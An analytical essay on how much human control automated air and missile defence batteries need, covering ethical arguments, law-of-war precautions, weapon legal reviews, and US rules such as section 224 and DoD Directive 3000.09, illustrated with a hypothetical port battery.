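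These reasons apply well to a Phalanx gun on a ship far from other traffic but poorly to the port battery. The battery covers 30 km of sky beside an air route, and its supervisors are no better than Patriot crews have been at staying alert through long, dull watches. Ramos also calls the sky structured and predictable, with little clutter to confuse sensors, but this was not true in the 2003 Iraq war, when many friendly jets were flying and Patriot shot down two of them. Enemark too considers most airspace uncluttered, but sensibly adds that the crew must be able to withdraw the system quickly if its surroundings become cluttered.

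Even a correct shot can kill bystanders. Wreckage from a destroyed missile falls to the ground, as does an interceptor that misses, and Enemark notes that a weapon fired at an incoming missile could hit a civilian aircraft farther away. Suppose a drone is heading for an empty quay and the battery destroys it over a residential street. The system classified the drone correctly and intercepted it, but the people on the street would have been safer if the battery had not fired. Waiting for an operator's review also carries a risk, because an object travelling at 250 metres per second gets a quarter of a kilometre closer to the port every second, and its wreckage would then land closer too.

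Missile defence software can also be used to attack. A classifier that labels tracks hostile could direct interceptors at aircraft taking off from an enemy's airfield as easily as at missiles approaching a port. An object's approach to a protected place is some evidence that it is a threat and a reason to stop it quickly. A military attacking an airfield chooses when to strike, so it usually has less excuse for skipping human approval. Permission to use automatic fire should therefore cover a particular use in a particular place, and lapse when a military moves the software to another task.

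Enemark also warns that human control is less meaningful when a crew can easily give it up by flipping a switch. This is a problem for step 3, which is such a switch. A lock that needs a second officer, or a timer that returns the battery to step 2, would at least make the switch harder to leave on.

### What meaningful human control requires

A standard usually called meaningful human control is meant to address these concerns together. It requires people to have enough knowledge, time and power to direct a weapon's use of force, but governments and scholars disagree about how much is enough. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for such control, called tracking and tracing.

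Tracking, in a sense unrelated to radar, means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. It would fire if the object were a missile and hold fire if it were an airliner, across a wide range of circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of image software that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Software that spares airliners because they keep to the air route has the same weakness, because the reason to spare them is that they carry people, and the route is only a sign of that.

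Tracing means that the system's actions lead back to at least one designer or user who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for its effects. This person need not be at the console. A drunk driver who cannot control the car at the moment of a crash is still responsible for having chosen to drink and drive. Likewise, a commander who understood the risks and switched on automatic fire can be responsible for a shot that nobody had time to stop. The condition fails if the programmers know the software's limits but leave responsibility to the commander, who accepts it but overestimates the software.

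Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot, so a battery at step 3 can meet both. A battery at step 2 can still fail both if its classifier relies on the wrong features and nobody involved understands this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also suggest changing a system's surroundings to suit its abilities, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. In air defence, the equivalent is to close the airspace during an attack, which Iran failed to do before it shot down Flight 752.

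The weakness of this account is that it does not specify whose reasons count or how reliably the system has to respond to them. Its authors accept that people with different values may disagree about whether a given system meets the standard. Meeting it also does not make an attack right, since a commander can use a fully controlled weapon to commit a crime.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would vary the required human control with the weapon's task, its surroundings and the way it works. They reject a single rule for all weapons, arguing that limits set in advance cannot account for civilians who arrive later, that a ban on all autonomy would rule out defences to which few people object, and that people may have too little time to use a veto as weapons get faster. By default, a person would choose the targets, and states would have to agree on each exception. A veto alone might be enough for a defensive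 system that targets only objects, in a sufficiently structured setting.

Even step 2 would need an agreed exception to this default, because the machine picks the target and a person merely approves it. At the port, automatic fire at low, fast tracks over a closed stretch of sea might qualify for an exception. Automatic fire beside an open air route probably would not, and a battery set to engage crewed aircraft would not qualify because its targets include people.

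Miller reaches a more permissive view by asking what the supervisor can actually do. He would prohibit weapons with a human out of the loop, and would prefer a human in the loop wherever that works militarily. That leaves three situations in which a human on the loop might be acceptable:

- **The supervisor can judge every shot.** The system waits long enough before firing, and people have enough information to decide reliably whether to stop it.
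- **There are too many attackers to judge one by one.** The supervisor can still stop the whole process, at the start or at any time during the attack. Miller's example is a warship under attack by a squadron of crewed aircraft, with no civilians nearby.
- **There is one attacker but no time for a reliable judgement.** Miller's example is a suicide pilot carrying a massively destructive bomb towards a city.

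Miller sees no duty to judge each attacker separately in the mass attack, but admits that the system might fire on an ally's aircraft. The crew of the *Gettysburg* made a similar mistake even though a person approved the shots. The warship example also conflicts with the dignity argument, because the attacking aircraft have pilots.

Miller and the German court differ most on the case of the suicide pilot. Miller thinks automatic fire could be justified even if the machine's classification is probably wrong, because the harm would be massive if it were right. He calls this an acute dilemma and says the answer depends on the circumstances. But if the same track is probably an airliner, his reasoning permits a shot that is hard to reconcile with the court's refusal to sacrifice some innocent people to save others.

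### Ethical conditions for each step

The arguments support different conditions at each step:

| Step | What would make it ethically acceptable |
|---|---|
| 1 | The crew has the time and information to classify tracks, and the government accepts the threats that this will miss |
| 2 | The operator has information besides the machine's label, is free to refuse, and knows which features the classifier relies on |
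| 3 | Approval would come too late in this attack; automatic fire covers only tracks very unlikely to carry people; a commander who understands the error rates accepts responsibility; a supervisor watches for changed conditions and can stop the system |
| 4 | All the conditions for step 3 hold continuously, because an attack could come at any moment and there is almost no crewed traffic nearby |

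A gun defending a warship in a war zone, far from air routes, might meet the conditions for step 4. The port battery does not, because on most days there is no attack to defend against, yet airliners are still at risk of being fired on by mistake. Miller also argues that lethal weapons with a human on the loop should generally not be used outside theatres of war.

Suppose tests proved that automatic fire killed half as many innocent people as the best human crew. Someone who objected only to the machine's errors would have to drop the objection, unless those errors harmed different people than the crew's would, or came all at once. That would settle most of the dispute about unmanned missiles away from air routes, which suggests that this dispute is mainly about facts rather than values.

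The same result would not persuade Owuamanam that a machine may select a crewed bomber as a target, because his objection does not depend on accuracy. It also would not settle whether a government may expose passengers to more danger to save a larger number of people on the ground. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about that, so a government that buys a more accurate classifier still has to decide how much risk the passengers should bear.

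## What the law of war requires when a machine identifies the target

In an armed conflict, the law of war (also called international humanitarian law) limits the risk a government may impose on passengers. It sets out what the government's forces may attack and how sure they must be before attacking. The main rules predate learned classifiers and place duties on people. It is hard to work out when those people must perform their duties if a machine identifies the target and a supervisor has 3 seconds left.

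### The duties that apply to an interception

Most of the rules are in *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. It defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so launching an interceptor to protect a port counts as an attack.

| Duty | Articles | What it means at the port |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 52(2) | The battery may fire at missiles and attack drones, but not at airliners |
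| Doubt | 50(1), 52(3) | A person of doubtful status counts as a civilian, and a normally civilian object counts as still in civilian use |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | The battery must hold fire if the expected civilian harm, such as from wreckage, would be excessive compared with the military advantage |
| Precautions | 57(2)(a)(i) and (ii) | Those who plan or decide on the attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm |
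| Cancellation | 57(2)(b) | The crew must stop the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one |

The drafters wrote these articles mainly to protect people on land. Under article 49(3), the articles cover air warfare that may harm civilians on the ground, including through wreckage falling on the port, but they do not directly protect passengers in the air. Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" for those passengers, whose protection otherwise depends on the separate law of air warfare. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes the same distinction between targets in the air and effects on land.

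HPCR's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009) restates that separate law. An international group of experts, convened by a Harvard University programme, adopted it by consensus. It does not bind anyone by itself, but it is much more specific than the treaty. Under the manual, forces must take all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft in flight is a military objective before attacking it, and they ought to use the best means available given how immediate the threat is. The evidence can include a visual sighting, replies to radio warnings, radar and infrared signatures, transponder codes, height and speed, and information from air traffic control. The points system in the 1987 Patriot manual uses only some of this evidence. A crew that has time to check the rest but fires on the label alone has probably not taken all feasible precautions.

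The treaty's rule on doubtful objects is poorly suited to an unidentified track. The rule covers objects that are normally civilian, such as a school, when it is unclear whether the enemy is using them. At the port, the crew does not know what the object is. HPCR applies the presumption of civilian use to airliners in flight, but that helps the passengers only once the crew suspects that the track is an airliner. Until then, the passengers' main protection is the duty to verify. HPCR's general test for doubtful objects would also work here. It requires the commander to have reasonable grounds, based on all information reasonably available at the time, to believe that the object is a military objective.

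Neither text says what probability counts as "reasonable grounds". Still, the test rules out firing at an object that is 99% likely to be an airliner, because a 1% chance that something is a missile is not a reasonable ground for believing that it is one. The formula for deciding when to fire allows that shot if the possible threat is large enough. Proportionality does not justify it, because that rule concerns incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target, and here the probable airliner is itself the target.

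An airliner can lose its protection, for example if someone uses it as a weapon. HPCR's rules then allow forces to attack it only if they cannot divert or otherwise control it, the circumstances are grave enough, and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. An appropriate level of command should decide whether to attack, and forces must warn the aircraft whenever circumstances permit. A classifier cannot make these judgements, so automatic fire should never cover a track classified as an airliner.

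An airliner that strays into an exclusion zone remains a protected civilian object, so closing the airspace makes a mistake less likely but does not entitle the battery to shoot at whatever enters. The defender must also follow the law even when the enemy breaks it. If a missile sends a civil transponder code, the attacker may be guilty of perfidy, but the port's crew must still take precautions for the next aircraft that sends one.

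### Which states these rules bind

By June 2025, 175 states had ratified the treaty, according to Wikipedia's *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Several major operators of missile defences are therefore not parties to it.

Customary law still binds states outside the treaty. It consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it, and most lawyers count distinction, proportionality and precautions among them. Queguiner explains that even before 1977, accepted doctrine required attacking commanders to take precautions, based on custom and a broad reading of older treaties. Such a state can dispute details, such as how far the presumption of civilian use extends, but it cannot plausibly argue that it may fire at airliners or need not check what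 it is firing at.

### When a change needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers examine the normal or expected use and need not foresee every misuse. According to the ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, a weapon may pass review for one use and fail for another.

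A review can therefore end in approval with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an armed driverless vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately in good conditions, but much less so at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewer should tell commanders about those limits, for example through the rules of engagement. At the port, a reviewer might approve automatic fire only away from the air route.

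Classification software needs a review too. *UK weapon reviews* (2016), published by the UK government, says that software for processing target data requires one. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome as a single weapon system because identifying a target and firing at it are parts of one continuous process. He would also review software that only suggests targets to people, since it influences what they attack. On that view, the port's classifier needs a review at step 2, even though an operator approves every shot. A state party that buys the system abroad must also carry out its own review rather than rely on the manufacturer's or another state's.

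Legal review of new weapons is a weaker safeguard in practice than it sounds. Buchan cites a 2019 article that could identify fewer than 20 countries conducting such reviews, and those countries keep most of the results secret. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and denies that article 36 is customary law, while HPCR's experts list a review before fielding as an obligation on all states. Buchan takes a position between the two, arguing that the general duty to ensure respect for the law of war, which binds everyone, requires a review before a weapon enters service, but not the earlier and broader reviews in article 36.

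Moving from step 2 to step 3 may require a new review, depending on what the first review covered. Buchan's test is whether there has been a material change. Under British guidance, new uses of existing equipment may need a review, and the Australian Department of Defence requires one for any "materially modified" weapon. If the original reviewers examined automatic fire over airspace like the port's, switching it on is using the weapon as approved. If they relied on an operator to catch the classifier's errors, removing the need for approval removes a safeguard their conclusion depended on, and the state should review the system again. Moving from step 3 to step 4 also changes the expected use, because the battery would then fire automatically on days when nearly everything in the sky is civilian.

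Software updates are harder to review, because they are frequent and some are urgent. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US military lawyers McKee and Colclough discuss a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that automated sensors no longer recognise them. The defenders may need to update their software within hours. Under US Army rules, if soldiers make a change that substantially alters a weapon's intended use or expected effects, the earlier legal opinion becomes invalid and a central office must issue a new one. McKee and Colclough doubt that this office can keep up. They suggest that unit lawyers could do a first review, or that headquarters could approve the basic system and let lawyers in the theatre of war check modifications. They do not settle when retraining on new enemy tactics becomes a substantial change.

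Other lawyers would review a weapon throughout its life. The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* proposes informing designers of the law at the start, determining whether the weapon is lawful before it is used, and monitoring it in service. Buchan thinks article 36 does not require continuous review.

The two positions may differ less than they seem to, because retraining can change which objects a classifier labels hostile, and that is hard to call immaterial. In practice, the first review could set maximum error rates for particular kinds of object and conditions. An update that stayed within these limits in fresh tests could enter service after a quick check by a unit lawyer. If it exceeded them, or if the battery began to engage a new kind of target, the full review would start again.

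### The law before a war starts

These targeting rules apply only in armed conflict, and the port battery will probably spend most of its service life in peacetime. The UN Charter then governs the use of force between states. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and the defence must be necessary and proportionate. Proportionality in self-defence concerns how much force a state needs to defend itself, whereas the law of war compares an attack's civilian harm with its military advantage. Green and Waters (2015) argue that the self-defence conditions may, in limited circumstances, also matter for targeting decisions during a war, although the law of war remains the main guide.

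A missile flying at the port is strong evidence of an armed attack, and the state does not have to wait for it to land. A hostile label from the system is much weaker evidence, because many such labels are wrong when attacks are rare.

Civil aircraft have separate protection. In 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, governments agreed to add article 3 bis to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and, if they intercept one, to avoid endangering those on board. The article leaves rights under the UN Charter unchanged, so a state could still claim self-defence against a hijacked airliner flying at a city. That argument does not help a state whose battery misclassified an ordinary flight,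 because the aircraft attacked nobody. The article contains no exception for honest mistakes, though lawyers may disagree about whether a reasonable mistake breaches it.

ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, restated the prohibition in 2026 and named advanced air defence systems among the technologies that endanger civil flights. It also named interference with satellite navigation, which could take an airliner off its route and make a classifier more likely to flag it as a threat.

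### Can a commander make the legal judgement beforehand?

A missile travelling at 750 metres per second leaves no time for anyone to apply these rules after it appears. Some lawyers and military thinkers hold that a commander can apply them earlier, by setting the targets, area, duration and conditions for firing. The wording of article 57 supports this view, since it places the duty to verify on those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes Liivoja and colleagues, who argue that a device far from its operator remains under command as long as an identifiable person directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour.

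Others want a person to judge closer to the moment of firing. Devitt also quotes Peter Asaro, a philosopher and critic of autonomous weapons, who holds that the person who verifies the target and starts the attack needs enough time to deliberate, as well as training and good information. According to Devitt, the ICRC's position requires effective supervision and the ability to intervene and switch the weapon off in time. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making* (2024) also seeks to preserve human judgement in legal decisions on the use of force. Governments are still negotiating over whether a treaty should settle the matter.

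Buchan notes that distinction, proportionality and precautions depend on context, which a commander usually knows better than a reviewer. This is a good reason not to leave everything to the ministry's lawyers, but it does not show that the commander must judge at the last second rather than half an hour earlier. When the commander must judge seems to differ from duty to duty.

A missile is a military objective by its nature, so distinction needs no further legal judgement once the battery has identified it correctly. Whether the identification is correct is a question of fact, for which the commander can prepare with test results. If the surroundings are stable, the commander can also settle most of the proportionality assessment in advance by mapping where wreckage would fall and preferring interceptions over water. That assessment no longer holds if a crowded ferry leaves the harbour and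 enters the area where wreckage would fall.

The duty to cancel an attack depends on something becoming apparent later, so nobody can perform it in advance. With a 70-second window, a supervisor watching the track may see it turn away, or may receive word from air traffic control. If the commander has assigned nobody to watch, very little can become apparent, and the state should not benefit from that omission. With a 3-second window, the duty adds little, because a person could hardly learn anything new in that time.

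Crewed aircraft require more judgement on the spot. If a medical aircraft strays over enemy territory through a navigational error, article 27 requires the enemy, once they recognise it, to make all reasonable efforts to order it to land, and to give it time to comply, before they attack. A battery that fires automatically within seconds cannot do this. The law therefore supports much the same limit as the dignity argument, that automatic fire should cover only tracks very unlikely to have people aboard.

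How long automatic fire stays on also matters. An officer who switches it on for 20 minutes, with a raid already on the screen, has decided on an attack in the ordinary sense of article 57. Leaving it on for a month means approving shots at objects not yet detected, in unpredictable traffic and weather, which makes it much harder to argue that the officer did everything feasible to verify each target.

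### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes recording such decisions in an advance control directive, which would apply to a weapon that acts when its commander cannot intervene. It would be similar to an advance care directive, in which a patient records which treatments to give or withhold if they later become unable to decide.

The commander would first rehearse with lawyers, engineers, operational experts and specialists in simulation and decision-making. They would simulate fast engagements at a slower speed so that the commander could work through each choice, then adjust the limits and run the simulations again. The resulting directive would describe the system and where it works reliably, the authorised missions, the legal rules and the commander's attitude to risk. It would separate the functions for which the manufacturer is responsible from those the commander authorises, and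 require records for a later investigation. UNIDIR, a UN research institute, catalogues air, land and naval scenarios with legal questions in its *Field manual* (2026), which could supply cases for the rehearsal.

A directive for the port might read as follows:

- **Targets:** tracks approaching the port faster than 500 metres per second.
- **Area:** the sea approaches, excluding places where wreckage would fall on houses or shipping.
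- **Duration:** 20 minutes, after which the battery returns to step 2 unless the commander renews the order.
- **Conditions:** both radars and the civil flight feed are working, and a supervisor is watching.

The speed limit is 500 metres per second because an object at that speed leaves a decision window of 20 seconds, exactly enough for one review. An operator can therefore check a single slower object before approving a shot, but not a faster one. Airliners cruise at about half that speed, so the objects that leave no time for approval are also very unlikely to be airliners. However, the limit does not help with a swarm of slow drones, and speed does not show whether a fast jet is friendly. The system can also misclassify a track, as Patriot did in 2003 when it classified an F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

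The medical comparison has limits. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life are complicated and change rapidly with the patient's condition. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions and that it will not change its mind. But a doctor can notice that a directive doesn't fit the patient, while a missile battery will carry out an unsuitable one exactly. Patients also accept risks to their own bodies, whereas the commander's directive puts other people at risk.

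Devitt shows how much the commander has to know. Just as consent to medical treatment may be invalid if the patient received misleading information, a commander who received only part of the test results cannot fairly take responsibility for the directive. A classifier's confidence figure cannot replace those results, because it measures how well the object matches the model, which may have little to do with what is really there. In Devitt's example, a sensor detects an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the object is actually a set of cardboard cut-outs of wheels.

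Devitt is a philosopher and leaves the specific legal requirements to others. The proposal cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. Its value is mainly practical, because a commander who writes a directive has to state the limits beforehand, and investigators can then compare the directive with what happened.

### Building legal limits into the system

Software could enforce some of a directive's limits. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering AI systems, including autonomous weapons, to identified legal persons. Machine-readable legal instruments, such as a military mission plan, would then govern each system, and software would check them whenever the system acts. The design includes a way to revoke a system's authority. The paper lists practical testing among the open questions.

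For the port, a check of this kind could confirm, before allowing a launch, that a track is inside the permitted area, that the 20 minutes have not run out, and that the commander has not withdrawn permission. The launcher that shot down Flight 752 had no such check. But the check relies on the same track data as the rest of the system, so if the radar gives the wrong position, the software could allow a launch at an aircraft outside the permitted area. It also cannot easily decide whether civilian harm would be "excessive", because that requires comparing the harm with the military advantage, and the law provides no scale for the comparison.

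Bruun and Goussac (2026), in *Collaboration without over-reliance*, warn states not to expect manufacturers to solve such problems. Companies make choices with legal consequences, including the threshold at which software classifies something as a target, yet few advertise any expertise in the law of war. Compliance also depends on where and how a military uses the system, which the designers do not control. The legal duties stay with the state, which needs its own way to test suppliers' claims. At the port, the military should therefore know who set the threshold for classifying an object as hostile and be able to change it.

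An average error rate is not enough to judge whether a system can be used lawfully, because the system may make many more errors with some kinds of aircraft than with others. Bruun and Bo (2025) argue in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI* that such bias may affect compliance with the rules on distinction, proportionality and especially precautions. If the port's classifier is much worse with small aircraft that have faulty transponders, a commander who knows this has to take precautions for them, such as requiring human approval before the system fires on slow tracks near an airfield.

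### The port battery in peace, crisis and attack

**In peacetime**, the battery may fire only in self-defence, and the classifier's label alone is not enough to show that an attack has begun. Step 4 is therefore very hard to justify. The crew should work at step 1 or 2, try to contact the aircraft and check the flight feed. The commander must know how many harmless flights the classifier is likely to label hostile in ordinary traffic, and which kinds it tends to mislabel.

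In a crisis, an attack is likely but has not started, and nobody knows what share of the tracks will be threats. If 1 in 500 is a threat, about a third of hostile labels will be wrong. Traffic also becomes less like the test data as airlines reroute flights and navigation signals fail. The commander needs to know how the classifier performs under those conditions, and should assume the worst if nobody has tested it. The government can warn pilots or close the route. The commander can also prepare the directive for very fast tracks, so that the port is defended against a surprise missile attack, while operators continue to approve shots at slower objects.

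The full law of war applies during a saturation attack in an armed conflict. The HPCR Manual defines "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The law therefore does not require a human to approve each shot if doing so would let most of the missiles through. But the commander must still have taken the precautions that were feasible before the attack, such as connecting the flight feed and planning where wreckage would fall.

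The battery's 99.8% precision during the attack would probably give reasonable grounds to fire if it held everywhere. On the air route, though, about 41% of hostile labels are wrong, so other evidence must support the label before anyone fires. Away from the route, the commander can allow automatic fire against slower tracks if tests show that the classifier rarely mistakes small civil aircraft for drones. The commander must therefore know the error rates for each area, how they change under jamming and decoys, and what share of the tracks are still threats. Once that share falls below about 1 in 100, there are no longer reasonable grounds for automatic fire against slower tracks, even if the 20 minutes have not run out.

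## National rules on approving supervised autonomy

The law of war places duties on whoever plans or decides on an attack, but it does not specify which official may switch on automatic fire or who must approve the weapon first. States settle those questions in their own laws and policies. The United States has published some of the most detailed rules, and one of the oldest is a sentence Congress passed in 1987.

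### The 1987 law on boost-phase defence

Section 224 of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) bars federal agencies from planning, funding or supporting the development of command systems that could open fire on ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". In the post-boost phase, the main engines have burned out and the missile is releasing its warheads. Congress wrote the section for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to intercept Soviet missiles partly from space, but the wording covers any agency and any later programme.

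Section 224 was still law in February 2025, according to an official compilation of the act from that month. Congress had repealed a neighbouring section in 2011 but kept section 224. The section affects interceptors in orbit but not the port battery, which targets missiles near the end of their flight.

The act does not define an "affirmative human decision". It could mean that a person must approve each shot, as at steps 1 and 2. The wording supports this, because the section covers any system that can "initiate the directing of damaging or lethal fire", and a system arguably does that each time it assigns an interceptor to a missile. On this reading, the act bars agencies from developing an automatic mode, even one they leave switched off.

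Alternatively, a commander could make the decision by switching on automatic fire for an attack, as at step 3. The phrase "an appropriate level of authority" partly supports this reading, because a senior official can authorise a defence once but can hardly approve interceptors one by one. If ten missiles are launched together and one official has 30 seconds in total, approving each shot separately leaves 3 seconds per missile.

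On either reading, a supervisor who merely fails to stop a shot has not made an affirmative decision. An order to switch on automatic fire must also concern a particular attack, or at least a particular crisis. Someone has to switch on any automatic system, so if an order given months earlier were enough, the section would prohibit almost nothing. Step 4 is therefore very hard to reconcile with the section.

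The choice between the readings affects how many interceptors the defence needs. The American Physical Society calculated that giving a person 30 seconds to decide whether to fire at ten solid-fuelled missiles would require 20,000 extra interceptors. If a commander could switch on automatic fire before any launch, the defence would not need the extra interceptors, but nobody would check whether a rising rocket was an attacking missile or a satellite launcher. A supporter of section 224 can argue that the whole purpose of a human decision is to prevent the defence from shooting down a satellite launcher by mistake. A critic can reply that the extra interceptors could make the defence too expensive to build, which would leave people unprotected.

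Having an official make one decision for the whole salvo, after its launch, would avoid part of this dispute. The official would use the 30 seconds to judge whether the attack was real, then authorise fire at all ten missiles. This would be an affirmative decision about identified missiles, though not approval of each shot. It would not save any of the 20,000 interceptors, because the first interceptor would still have to wait 30 seconds.

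### Directive 3000.09 and its senior review

For other US weapons, the main rule is Directive 3000.09, a Department of Defense policy first issued in 2012. The basic standard in its latest published revision, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

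It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition covers steps 3 and 4, even when a supervisor is watching. Steps 1 and 2 are "semi-autonomous" because an operator still selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify targets, rank them and even time the shot, as long as the operator controls which targets it engages. The operator may select a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class of target.

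An autonomous weapon needs two approvals from senior officials, unless an exemption applies. A weapon with both automatic and semi-automatic modes counts as autonomous for this purpose.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
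| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, procedures and training make it possible |
| Failures | The design minimises them and accounts for risks to non-targets | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Testers have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
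| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

The design must also keep each engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must stop or request an operator's input before continuing. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval.

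These are sensible things to check, but the directive sets no maximum error rate. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. A missed threat therefore also counts as a failure, but the officials decide what level is acceptable. They would comply with the directive whether they approved the port's classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 or insisted on 1 in 365,000.

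The review also comes late, because moving from step 1 to step 2 does not trigger it, even though the operator starts to rely on the machine's label at that point. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) favours updating the existing definitions. A modest update could keep the present categories and require a review whenever software takes over classification.

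### The exemption for missile defence

Many missile defences do not need the senior review. The directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons that engage "materiel targets" (equipment) for "local defense" against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapons must protect an installation with people in it or a crewed platform, such as a ship. The port battery would qualify if the port counts as an installation, which seems likely for a naval base and less certain for a commercial harbour.

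The exemption covers only the senior review. An exempt weapon still needs realistic tests, a legal review and controls that allow human judgement, and officials must document why it qualifies. If a commander wants to use it for something else, such as firing at aircraft taking off from an enemy airfield, the senior officials must approve that use.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Weapons such as Phalanx do a narrow job that navies have understood for decades, and review by three senior officials could delay an urgent upgrade to ships. But the wording leaves three problems.

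The definition of supervision may exclude the fastest attacks. It requires that operators be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The port's supervisor has about 3 seconds to stop a shot at a track moving at 750 metres per second. If that track is a friendly jet, the first interceptor may kill the pilot even if the supervisor can prevent a second launch. Read strictly, the exemption therefore does not cover the time-critical attacks for which the department wrote it. A looser reading, which requires only that the crew can shut down a malfunctioning battery, keeps the exemption useful but makes supervision a weak safeguard.

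The exemption also has no time limit. A battery intended to defend against saturation attacks can qualify even if its crew leaves automatic fire on through months of ordinary air traffic. The directive treats steps 3 and 4 alike, although a "hostile" label is far less reliable in a quiet period than during a large attack.

The word "materiel" does not clearly exclude crewed aircraft either, since a bomber is equipment with people inside. The 2012 version of the directive ruled out "selecting humans as targets", whereas the 2023 version limits the exemption to equipment. Anyone persuaded by the dignity argument would want the directive to explicitly require a senior review for automatic fire at crewed aircraft.

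### Can "local defense" cover a whole country?

Applying the exemption to a national shield such as Golden Dome would require a much broader reading of it. Supporters of that reading could cite the 2023 revision, which includes "networked defense" by weapons that are not at the installation they protect. They could describe a national shield as a network defending thousands of installations at once.

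That reading makes the word "local" almost meaningless. A battery that protects one base using a radar 100 km away fits the text easily, but a system that protects every city and field in a country does not. Interceptors in orbit fit worst. They would attack a missile before anyone could calculate exactly where it would land, so nobody could name the installation they were defending.

A national shield that fired automatically should therefore go through the senior review. If a person approved each engagement, the shield would be semi-autonomous and would not need the review. Boost-phase interceptors are also subject to section 224.

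The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but not section 224, because department policy cannot override an act of Congress. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing such a waiver, with its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration.

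The duty to notify Congress of waivers is useful, but the notice may arrive only after the weapon has been in combat, because wars can be short. The Israel-Iran war of June 2025 lasted twelve days. The rule also does not cover weapons exempt from review, since they need no waiver. Congress could therefore receive a notice about an experimental attack drone but not about a missile defence battery at a port that fires automatically beside an air route.

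### What the Pentagon discloses, and what it may change

In *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, the Pentagon defended the 2023 revision as evidence of its commitment to being a transparent global leader on military AI. The rules are public, but DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that officials would not discuss which weapons had been, were being or would be reviewed. There may be good reasons to hide a weapon's abilities from an enemy, but outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped a bad design.

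Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that the revision made "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" and that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon, Breaking Defense reported. The directive sets a procedure, and the result depends on the officials who follow it.

Details of the 2023 directive may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

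The memorandum tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers", but also to ensure that AI systems are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". A system that a supervisor can monitor and stop meets that definition, so a revised directive could follow the memorandum without requiring anyone to approve a shot. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as central to the argument over how far the military should go with AI.

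Bloomberg News reviewed a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine suggests that the Pentagon expects humans to supervise more and approve less. It foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, published by NDTV. It also states that relying on AI alone poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Patriot and Aegis can both select and engage targets automatically, so the second claim is accurate only if their older, rule-based software does not count as AI.

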